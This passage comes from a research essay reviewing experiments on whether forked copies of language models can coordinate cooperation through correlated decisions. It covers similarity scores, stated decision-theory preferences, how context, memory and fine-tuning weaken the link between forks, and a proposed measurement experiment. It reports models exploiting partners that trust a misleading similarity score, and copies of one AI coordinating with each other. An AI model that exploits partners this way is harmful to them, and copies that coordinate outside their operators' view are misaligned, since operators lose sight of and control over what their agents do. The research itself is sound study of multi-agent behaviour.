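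All the scores fell between 62% and 99% except the agreement rate on the hard academic questions, where the models often gave different answers. Agreement rates depended mainly on the choice of questions, but the models' own ratings depended mainly on which model gave them. Two agents can therefore rate each other differently, and the one that gives the higher rating may cooperate while the other defects. Ratings were lower when the models saw only answers, so much of the perceived similarity came from reading another model's reasoning.

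The average payoffs show how often the models cooperated. In the standard payoff table, each decision to cooperate raises the pair's total by one point, so the average payoff per player is 1 plus the share of cooperative choices. The table below gives that share for each kind of score.

| Questions | Agreement rate | Model's rating from answers | From reasoning | From both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
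| Newcomb's problem and similar | 43% | 71% | 62% | 55% |
| Personality | 71% | 40% | 80% | 63% |
| Moral choices | 73% | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Hard academic questions | 2% | 41% | 57% | 62% |

GPT 5.4 mini, one of the five models, had defected at every stated score. If it also defected in every game here, and the five models counted equally, the average cooperation rate could not exceed 80%. The best results would then be close to the maximum for these models. Kundu and colleagues roughly compared their results with those for the mechanisms in *CoopEval*, which used somewhat different models. Agreement on moral or personality questions would rank second among those mechanisms, just above mediation, in which players can delegate their move to a third party.

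The columns also show a serious weakness. The same five models played the same game throughout, but cooperation ranged from 2% to 73% depending on which questions the researchers used to calculate the agreement rate. Changing the questions changed only the agreement rate given in the prompt, not how the models decide.

Some of these numbers also overstate similarity. Two random guessers would agree on 49.4% of the moral questions, so an agreement rate of 75% is only about 0.51 after correction for chance. Some of the questions are very easy, such as whether a surgeon should follow procedure or make a critical mistake, so two models that agree on them may still disagree about whether to defect.

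GPT 5.4 mini agreed with the other models often enough on the moral and personality questions to earn a high similarity score. But it defects at every score, so its *b* is zero with any partner. A partner that trusts the score and cooperates gets 0, while GPT 5.4 mini gets 3. The test of how each agent plays the game itself would have exposed this, but it wasn't one of the four sources used for the real scores.

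A pair of models can cooperate reliably in these experiments without being linked in the sense that matters for *b*. Gemma always cooperates at a score of 90%, so anyone who knows this can already predict what two copies will do, and neither copy's choice is further evidence about the other's. The experiments therefore measure how models respond to information that they are similar. Testing whether that information is correct would require paired decisions that vary for reasons the two agents might share.

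### Telling a model that it faces itself

Forks are more likely to know that they share a model than to have a similarity score. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel examined whether that knowledge matters in itself. They analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models, varying whether the partner was the same model and whether it would reach the same conclusion. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. Their apparent loyalty to copies came from inferring how the partner would choose.

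This is the right response under the evidential argument, and it would make models harder to fool with a shared name alone. But Za and colleagues found large differences between model families, including opposite responses to the same instruction to be rational. That instruction is ambiguous in a game against a copy, because causal and evidential theorists disagree about what rationality requires there. After a model had been observed in five to ten scenarios, a simple method could explain about half of the variation in its behaviour in new ones.

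Long and Teplica told models only who they were playing in a public goods game. They told some models that their partner was "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. In each of 20 rounds, both players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split them equally, so each point contributed lowered the player's own payoff by 0.2 points and raised the partner's by 0.8. In a single round, the cooperation threshold would be 1/4.

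The researchers also instructed the models to prioritise either the common good or their own payoff, or gave no such instruction. The table shows the change in average contribution, in points per round, when models were told they were playing themselves and both players had the same instruction. In the second study, the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped reminding models whom they were playing, and no longer asked for reasoning.

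| Model | First study, common good | First study, own payoff | Second study, common good | Second study, own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

Similarity-based reasoning would produce the increase among selfish models in the first study, but it is harder to explain the decrease among public-spirited models that way. Long and Teplica suggest that the name may have made the public-spirited models think about their partner's abilities and grow wary of defection. The reminders may also have influenced them. In one game, Claude wrote that it had received "the SEVENTH reminder about the game rules and playing against 'Claude Sonnet 4'".

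Most of the effect disappeared in the second study, and for two of the selfish models it reversed. A 20-round game also gives players a reason to build trust, so even a higher contribution in the first round doesn't necessarily reflect a belief that the players' choices are correlated.

In a third study, four instances of one model actually played each other. Knowing this raised contributions by up to 2.5 points for Claude when it was instructed to pursue the common good, and for Qwen3 when it was instructed to pursue its own payoff. Llama 4 contributed less when instructed to pursue its own payoff, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Overall, 7 of the 12 combinations of model and instruction produced a significant difference, so a shared name evidently affects models, but an operator could not predict the direction without testing.

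### Games that reward matching and games that reward differing

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that their partner ran the same model, then had independent instances play single rounds of seven kinds of two-player game without communicating. They scored each pair on a scale from −1 for the worst possible joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for doing only as well as in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium.

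The two most capable models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well. Gemini 3.5 Flash got the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four kinds, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the public goods game and a game in which the players want to match but prefer different outcomes. The other 11 models, which have open weights and 1 to 14 billion parameters, did much worse, and most scored 0.2 to 0.65 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

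Those middling scores are weak evidence of reasoning about similarity. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, this measure equals the share of cooperative choices, so two players who toss coins would score 0.5. The study also had no comparison group of models that didn't know whom they were playing, so it cannot show how much the shared identity contributed.

Many of the smaller models did well when both players gained by choosing the same action, but several scored below −0.5, near the worst possible result, when both gained by choosing different actions. Sinishaw and colleagues explain that two copies with the same information tend to make the same choice, and knowing that they are copies gives them no way to decide who does what.

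GPT-5.6 Luna nevertheless scored at least 0.86 in these games. Two copies that randomise independently with the same probabilities can't score that high, because they will often collide. Its instances must have based a convention on some difference between their situations, most plausibly their positions as Player 1 and Player 2. A small difference in context can therefore help forks divide up roles, though it may also weaken the argument for expecting them to make identical choices.

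The models had more trouble in larger groups, as Kundu and colleagues also found. In games between teams of two or three agents with three actions each, nearly every model scored below the Nash benchmark in nearly every kind of game. The researchers left the two strongest models out of these tests because of the cost.

### Stated views on decision theory

Researchers can also ask models directly which decision theory they favour. The main tool is DTBench, a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and related cases, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 407 of its 537 questions test understanding and have correct answers. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, such as whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy that chooses later without seeing the agent's move.

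More capable models tend to give answers that favour EDT over CDT. Kundu and colleagues report that Oesterheld and his co-authors first found this trend, and that Anthropic found it again when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal survey, found that all the major models took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, which is the combination FDT recommends.

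The scores don't always reflect a model's preference between decision theories. Cooper, a co-author of the question set, examined the cases in which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. Sixteen came from questions that also test something else. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that a system will learn to behave more like CDT. Opus answered "no" every time, which counts as a CDT answer but may not reflect a preference for CDT. Cooper thinks EDT and FDT agree in 13 of the 17 remaining cases, so most of those 17 answers didn't favor FDT over EDT.

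Training can change these views. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports on Kimi K2.6, one of the models that cooperated at high similarity scores in Kundu and colleagues' study. It was trained on games resembling the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. Afterwards, 24 of its DTBench answers had changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT. One possible reason is that copies sampled separately sometimes choose differently. If training rewards each copy for its own points, a copy that defects then gets more reward than one that cooperates against the same partner.

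In the same experiment, the newer models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as their preferred theory in all 100 replies. But this stated preference may not carry over into how models play games. An agent that followed FDT should cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet GPT-5.6 Luna, a model related to Sol, scored only about one half in such games when it had information that its partner was the same model.

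Luna's result still differs from GPT 5.4 mini's, which never cooperated even with a partner described as 100% similar. The prompts differed, so the comparison is loose, but large changes between versions are common. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. An operator would therefore have to repeat Kundu and colleagues' experiment on the version it deploys.

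## How the link between forks weakens as their contexts diverge

When a running model splits into two forks, both start with the same weights and context, so only their random draws can make them choose differently. After that, every message, tool result and stored note can make their choices diverge. Kundu and colleagues call for studies of similarity that changes over time. The closest evidence so far comes from experiments on how one model's answers change when its context or weights change.

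### What pulls two forks apart

To compare the causes with a simple model, suppose that shared training inclines both forks either towards cooperating or towards defecting in an unfamiliar game, with equal probability, and that neither fork can tell in advance which. Given that inclination, they choose independently. A fork's response gap is the difference between its cooperation rates under the two inclinations. For a fork that cooperates half the time overall, *b* is its own gap multiplied by its partner's. If both forks cooperate 90% of the time when inclined towards cooperating and 10% when inclined towards defecting, each has a gap of 0.8 and *b* is 0.64. Anything that narrows either gap lowers *b*.

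In this example, *b* is only 0.64 even before the contexts differ, because the copies make separate random draws. Each word a model samples also becomes part of the context for the next one, so two copies that begin their reasoning with different words soon have different contexts.

Irrelevant context, such as a weather report, should not change either gap. If it has an effect, it will probably most affect a fork that is nearly indifferent between its options.

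Context that bears on the choice can close a gap completely. A fork that has read a long record of broken promises might defect whether its training inclines it to cooperate or to defect. Its gap and its sibling's *b* are then both zero. After a less damaging record, the fork might cooperate 50% of the time if its training inclines it to cooperate and 10% if its training inclines it to defect. Its gap is then 0.4, and its sibling's *b* falls from 0.64 to 0.32. The fork's own *b* is slightly higher than its sibling's, at 0.38, because the fork cooperates less often overall.

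Drift in persona or goals can also close the gap, even when it makes a fork kinder. A fork that comes to care about its partner's client may cooperate whatever its training would otherwise incline it to do, so its choice no longer depends on anything it shares with its sibling. A persona that enjoys disagreeing could make the gap negative.

Stored memories make differences between forks last beyond a single conversation. They can also make the link between forks stronger for some decisions than for others, because a memory system that retrieves notes by topic might supply a record of broken promises for one decision and leave it out of the next.

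Divergence can also help forks. Some of the games that Sinishaw and colleagues studied reward players for choosing different actions, and forks with different histories have more ways to decide who takes which role.

### Changing the input and changing the function

Meulemans and colleagues describe their embedded agents as reasoning that "similar agents behave similarly in similar situations". New memories make the forks' situations less similar, since the forks then apply the same function to different inputs. Training makes the agents themselves less similar, because a fork with new weights applies a different function even to an old input.

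For an agent that follows EDT, the distinction doesn't affect *b* if the resulting choices are the same. If a set of notes and a round of training would each narrow a fork's gap to 0.4, its sibling's *b* is 0.32 either way.

The distinction matters for restoring or predicting the link. An operator can make the forks exact copies again by clearing their notes or giving both the same ones. After a weight update, no context is certain to make them match. A fork that receives its sibling's notes can predict the sibling's choice by working out what it would do if the notes were its own, because both forks compute the same function. If the sibling has had further training, it computes a different function, so the prediction may be wrong.

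An update also changes how a fork behaves in every context, including ones with no obvious connection to the training data. Forks with identical weights can treat anything they discover about their own inclinations as evidence about each other, although that evidence may not carry over to a very different context. An update gives one fork inclinations that the other lacks.

The distinction between a change of context and a change of weights matters more under FDT. An agent that chooses a whole policy can choose what both forks do in their different contexts, as long as the forks share their weights. On the strict reading, a retrained fork computes a different function, so the choice of policy no longer determines what that fork does.

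### Three ways the link could decay

The three models below are illustrations with invented numbers. They show how much depends on the shape of the decay.

In the constant-risk model, every difference between the forks has the same small chance of breaking the link. If that chance is 0.01, *b* is 0.99ⁿ after *n* differences. It falls to 1/2 after about 69 differences and 1/5 after about 160.

In the floor model, separate experience wears away part of the link, while the shared weights preserve the rest. If *b* starts at 0.95 and falls towards 0.3 at a rate of 0.02 per interaction, then after *t* interactions

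*b* = 0.3 + 0.65 · exp(−0.02*t*).

It crosses 1/2 after about 59 interactions and never crosses 1/5.

In the single-fact model, *b* stays constant until one fork learns a decisive fact, and then the link ends immediately. In the table, this is assumed to happen at the 30th interaction.

| Differences or interactions | Constant risk | Floor | Single fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
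| 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0 |

The constant-risk and floor curves stay within 0.09 of each other for the first hundred steps, so they would be hard to distinguish with a short test. By 200 steps, only forks in the floor model should still cooperate in a game with a threshold of 1/5.

The average *b* across pairs can also fall smoothly, as in the constant-risk model, even when each pair's link breaks suddenly. For example, if each interaction has a 1% chance of bringing the decisive fact, about half of all pairs will have lost their link after 69 interactions. A fork can search its own context for such a fact, but it usually can't see its sibling's.

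The constant-risk model resembles a suggestion from an online forum. *Logical Correlation* proposes placing pairs of programs on a spectrum, and in a related discussion one participant tentatively suggested that the correlation might fall exponentially with every bit of source code in which two programs differ. The gains from cooperation would then have to outweigh an exponential loss. The suggestion covered only programs that no selection process had shaped and that do not try to be correlated.

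Another participant replied, also tentatively, that one should count differences at some level of abstraction above bits, and gave an argument from evolution. Because an organism's parts rely on each other, a mutation that drastically changed what one part does would usually harm the whole, and selection would tend to remove it. Surviving genomes therefore tolerate many small changes. Heat-shock proteins, for example, help cells function normally despite some mutations.

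The reply seems right for trained networks. Rounding a large model's weights changes billions of bits but usually alters its behaviour only slightly, while putting the words "always defect" in its prompt adds about a hundred bits and can determine whether it cooperates.

### Irrelevant text

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tested eight models on four sets of questions with known answers. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of meaningless letter strings before the question. The 20 runs with added text used ten different texts, twice each.

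Average accuracy hardly changed, and for GPT-5.5 it never changed by more than 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy on individual questions did change, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out. After a correction for sampling noise, the average size of the change per question ranged from 0.8 to 13.6 points across models and question sets, and was at most 4.9 points for GPT-5.5. Most of the change came from the tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most.

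Even ten tokens had some effect. In GPT-5.5, the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions stopped growing after 100 tokens, which favours the floor model with a quick early fall. In GPT-5.4, the loss was still growing at 10,000 tokens. Neither result fits a constant risk per token. Even a risk of one in a thousand would leave *b* near zero after 10,000 tokens, but most answers in this experiment barely changed.

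The length of the text also affected which questions changed. In GPT-5.5, the effect of 10 tokens on individual questions had a correlation of 0.54 with the effect of 100 tokens, but 0.24 with the effect of 10,000. A fork that has just started and one that has worked all day could be equally accurate and still fail on different questions.

Two forks with irrelevant text in their contexts may differ less from each other than either does from a fresh copy, because the text shifts both partly in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues averaged over ten texts, so they measured shifts that meaningless text tends to cause in general, which both forks would share. The effects of different kinds of irrelevant text, including web pages and earlier unrelated questions, were also correlated, on average by 0.37 on one question set and 0.24 on another. Between different models, the average correlation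 was zero on both sets.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) suggests why most answers stay the same when an irrelevant sentence is added. The internal signal the researchers measured for the question's own subject stayed effectively the same, but information about the irrelevant subject also reached the point where the model predicts its answer. A strong preference would presumably withstand this interference better than a weak one.

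Choices without a right answer are closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories with no moral relevance, such as an account of a picnic or a foul smell, before more than 1,300 two-option moral choices. When both options broke a moral rule, the stories moved the four models' probabilities by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. The shifts were generally smaller when one option was clearly better, except in a small Llama model, where unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the better option by nearly 30 points.

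How much such a shift lowers *b* depends on its direction. Suppose a story moves a fork's cooperation rates from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%. Its gap falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and its *b* with an unaffected sibling falls from 0.64 to 0.48, just below the threshold in the standard table. If the story instead raises both rates by ten points, the gap and *b* stay the same. The averages that Shaw and colleagues report don't distinguish these cases, though they do show that forks near indifference are the easiest to move. The study didn't vary the amount of text, so it doesn't provide evidence for any particular decay curve.

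### Long conversations and stored memories

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them something to do, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When the other model used deliberate persuasion, the figure for GPT-5 rose to 72.7%.

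Ordinary work had smaller effects. Six models read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures and then answered survey questions. Their stated positions changed in 6.7% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 27.2% for Grok 4, with the other models in between. When the models did their own research on the same subjects, their positions changed in 1.7% of cases for GPT-5 and at most 10.8% for any model.

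These figures measure how far one model moves from its starting point, while *b* depends on whether two forks move together. Reading a text consistently moved a model's stated positions towards the text's politics, so forks that read the same book would probably move the same way and might stay closely linked, while forks that read opposing books would move apart.

An operator may find it hard to tell which parts of a fork's reading matter. Geng and colleagues masked up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to a survey question, but this didn't consistently reduce the shift in the model's answers. The influence seemed to come from the framing of the whole text.

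During persuasion, the models' stated positions changed early and then levelled off, which favours the floor model. But the models' actions, which the researchers inferred mainly from their choice of tools, kept changing as conversations grew from two rounds to ten. Ten rounds are too few to show whether actions would eventually level off too.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of one model play each other for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the copies could see. Players in a repeated game can reward and punish each other, so the cooperation rates don't measure *b*. They do show how strongly a record of past rounds can change what the same weights produce.

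Across four games, longer memory reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 model-game combinations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two past rounds, 84.9% with three, 36.2% with five and 20.6% with 80. Five of the seven models almost always cooperated in that game when they could see at least one past round.

GPT-OSS-20B lost most of its cooperation between three and five visible rounds, a much sharper drop than a constant risk per round would produce. The content of the rounds mattered more than their number. When researchers kept 80 rounds of a trust game visible but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. It fell again step by step as they restored more of the real record. This gradual fall counts against the single-fact model, at least in this game, and suggests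 that evidence about partners accumulates.

Liu and colleagues also paired copies with unequal memories, which comes closest to a test of diverged forks. In the trust game, a copy of Llama 4 Scout that could see 80 rounds cooperated 28 percentage points less often than its partner, which had the same weights but could see only two rounds.

Small random differences can grow once they enter such records. With 40 rounds visible in the Traveler's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2% cooperation over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. One run must have been mostly cooperative and the other two mostly not, although all three used the same model and settings. Forks from different runs would have very different records when they played each other.

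Memory affects models differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all seven of Liu and colleagues' models cooperated more when they could see one past round than when they saw none. But in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash moved around a plane and played the game with their neighbours, and even a minimal memory drastically reduced cooperation.

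Written reasoning seems to make models less sensitive to meaningless text and more sensitive to relevant records. Zhang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4.1's average change per question from 4.3 to 1.3 points on one question set. Liu and colleagues found that, with 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated without written reasoning but cooperated only 6.9% of the time with it, in the game where reasoning made the most difference to that model. Reasoning may help a model ignore meaningless text while giving it more opportunity to think about past defections.

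### Further training

Training on one game can change a fork's choices in others. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on reasoning that emphasised long-term benefits in a public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. In the trust game, which was not in the training data, it rose from 34.8% to 100%. Scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming changed little, so an operator who compared the tuned and untuned forks on those tests might wrongly conclude that they still made similar choices.

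A more cooperative fork can be less closely linked to its sibling. The tuned model, for example, cooperates almost whatever happens, so its response gap is close to zero. In a single round, an evidential reasoner that knew this would defect against it.

*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly reports that after models were trained on choices meant to imitate depression, their next-word probabilities also shifted on neutral and ambiguous prompts. A fork that receives such an update may therefore diverge from its sibling even on decisions that seem unrelated to the training.

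Some of the shared machinery survives even extensive training, which favours the floor model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The comparison focused on the attention heads behind the model's tendency to agree with a wrong answer. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. The two versions shared seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late heads. But the tuned model's ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect that the same heads had in the base model. So two forks can use the same parts even though those parts influence their choices to very different degrees.

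The amount of internal change is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), three models reorganised internally during fine-tuning but still refused only about 2% to 3% of harmful requests. In a fourth, Phi-3, refusals rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the training objective.

Results from older models may also understate the effect of later training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) measured how closely models match human behaviour before and after the training that follows initial text prediction. The average gap between the two versions grew from an effect size of 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. None of these studies measured how strongly the choices of two differently trained forks correlate, so they support a floor on that correlation only indirectly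 and give no value for it.

### An experiment to trace the curve

A direct test would measure how response gaps change as forks diverge. A researcher would save one model's state, including its instructions and history, make pairs of forks from it, and give each fork different additional text. The text would range in length from nothing to 100,000 tokens, and in relevance from meaningless strings and routine office work to records of how other agents kept or broke promises. Both forks in each pair would then face the same single-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

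To find out whether the forks still respond alike, the researcher would add the same consideration to both prompts and repeat the game with many different considerations. Examples might be an argument about similar reasoners, an unusual description of the stakes, or a remark about the partner's character. Their effects should be hard to predict, because an obviously decisive consideration would make almost any two agents move together. Repeated runs would give each fork's probability of cooperating under each consideration, *p*₁ and *p*₂. If the forks draw separately, the first fork's *b* is

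*b* = Cov(*p*₁, *p*₂) / (*m*(1 − *m*)),

where *m* is the first fork's average cooperation rate. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the two probabilities tend to rise and fall together across considerations.

Suppose that just after the split, half of the considerations lead both forks to cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10%. The covariance is 0.16, *m* is 1/2 and *b* is 0.64. After 10,000 tokens of case notes, the second fork's rates might be 70% and 30%. The first fork's *b* would then fall to 0.32. Both forks would still cooperate half the time on average, so a test that recorded only average cooperation would not show the change.

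Sampling noise could be mistaken for divergence. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by repeatedly drawing groups of answers from the runs without added text and measuring how much the groups differed by chance. The same method would show how much two forks with identical contexts appear to differ. The covariance needs less correction because independent sampling errors in the two forks tend to cancel out.

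Experimenters should also run the procedure on an unrelated model, as a control. If its probabilities follow a fork's almost as closely as the sibling's do, the considerations probably affect any competent reasoner in much the same way, and common origin adds little to the correlation. The control's internal representations should also be quite different from the forks', since *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* found more cooperation between models with similar representations.

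The full experiment would require 1.6 million replies, with five lengths, four levels of relevance, 50 pairs of forks for each combination, 40 considerations and 20 runs per fork. Reading the probabilities of the two possible answers directly, as Shaw and colleagues did, would reduce the number to 80,000. But the models could not then reason before answering, and reasoning changes how context affects the choice. A separate version could give the forks identical contexts and different amounts of further training.

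This design would probably miss rare decisive facts. If one deployment in 500 contains such a fact, a sample of 100 forks has about an 82% chance of containing none. The researcher should also report the spread across pairs, because an average *b* of 0.6 could mean that every pair is moderately linked, or that 60% of pairs are perfectly linked and the rest not at all.

Text that a researcher adds may also affect a fork differently from a history that the fork helped to create. Deployed forks influence which notes they keep and which tasks they do next, so small differences may reinforce each other.

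Finally, the estimate would depend on the list of considerations, and it would be too high for a fork that already knows how it tends to respond to a given consideration.

### When forks disagree about the link

Even with a reliable curve, each fork would have to judge how far the pair had diverged. Suppose the constant-risk model holds for the assistant at the law firm and its sibling at the hospital. If the law firm's fork counts 40 differences in its own history and forgets about its sibling's, it estimates *b* at 0.67. If the hospital's fork has another 40, *b* is actually 0.45, and the law firm's fork should defect in the standard table.

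A fork trained to predict its own behaviour might still predict an untrained sibling badly. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), fine-tuning made models far better at predicting their own behaviour, but it also changed that behaviour.

The general form of Kundu and colleagues' *b*-similarity equilibrium lets each player have its own *b*. Suppose the law firm's fork puts *b* at 0.6 and the hospital's fork puts it at 0.4. The game then has no *b*-similarity equilibrium. Mutual defection fails because the law firm's fork expects 1.2 from switching to cooperation, compared with 1 from staying. Mutual cooperation fails because the hospital's fork expects 2.2 from switching to defection, compared with 2 from staying. No shared mixture of the two actions works either, since the law firm's fork would always want to cooperate more and the hospital's fork less. If each fork acts on its own estimate,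 the law firm's fork cooperates and gets 0, while the hospital's fork defects and gets 3.

If the law firm's fork learned its sibling's estimate, it could predict the defection, and its own *b* would fall to zero. To cooperate, a fork therefore needs both a high estimate and reason to believe that its sibling's estimate is also above the threshold.

That is hardest to ensure near the threshold. Suppose a careful test puts *b* at 0.55, and each fork's own estimate differs from this by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the standard table, each fork then cooperates 69% of the time, and the two make different choices 43% of the time. Because their choices now depend on separate errors, neither is evidence about the other, and the forks lose the correlation that was supposed to justify cooperating. Mismatches would occur in fewer than 1% of games if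 the test had put *b* at 0.8, and they would also be very rare with *b* at 0.55 in a game with a threshold of 1/5.

Models that switch sharply from defection to cooperation, as some did in Kundu and colleagues' experiment, are especially vulnerable to small disagreements of this kind. If a model's cooperation rises gradually, two slightly different estimates will usually lead to similar cooperation rates.

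Forks could avoid some of these disagreements by adopting a rule before they split, such as cooperating with each other whenever the threshold is 1/5 or lower. If the floor model holds with a floor of 0.3, they can follow this rule without knowing how far they have diverged. A rule for the standard table would need a cut-off, and the forks would have to agree on when they had reached it. Under either rule, a fork that becomes certain its sibling will comply regardless could still gain a point by defecting.
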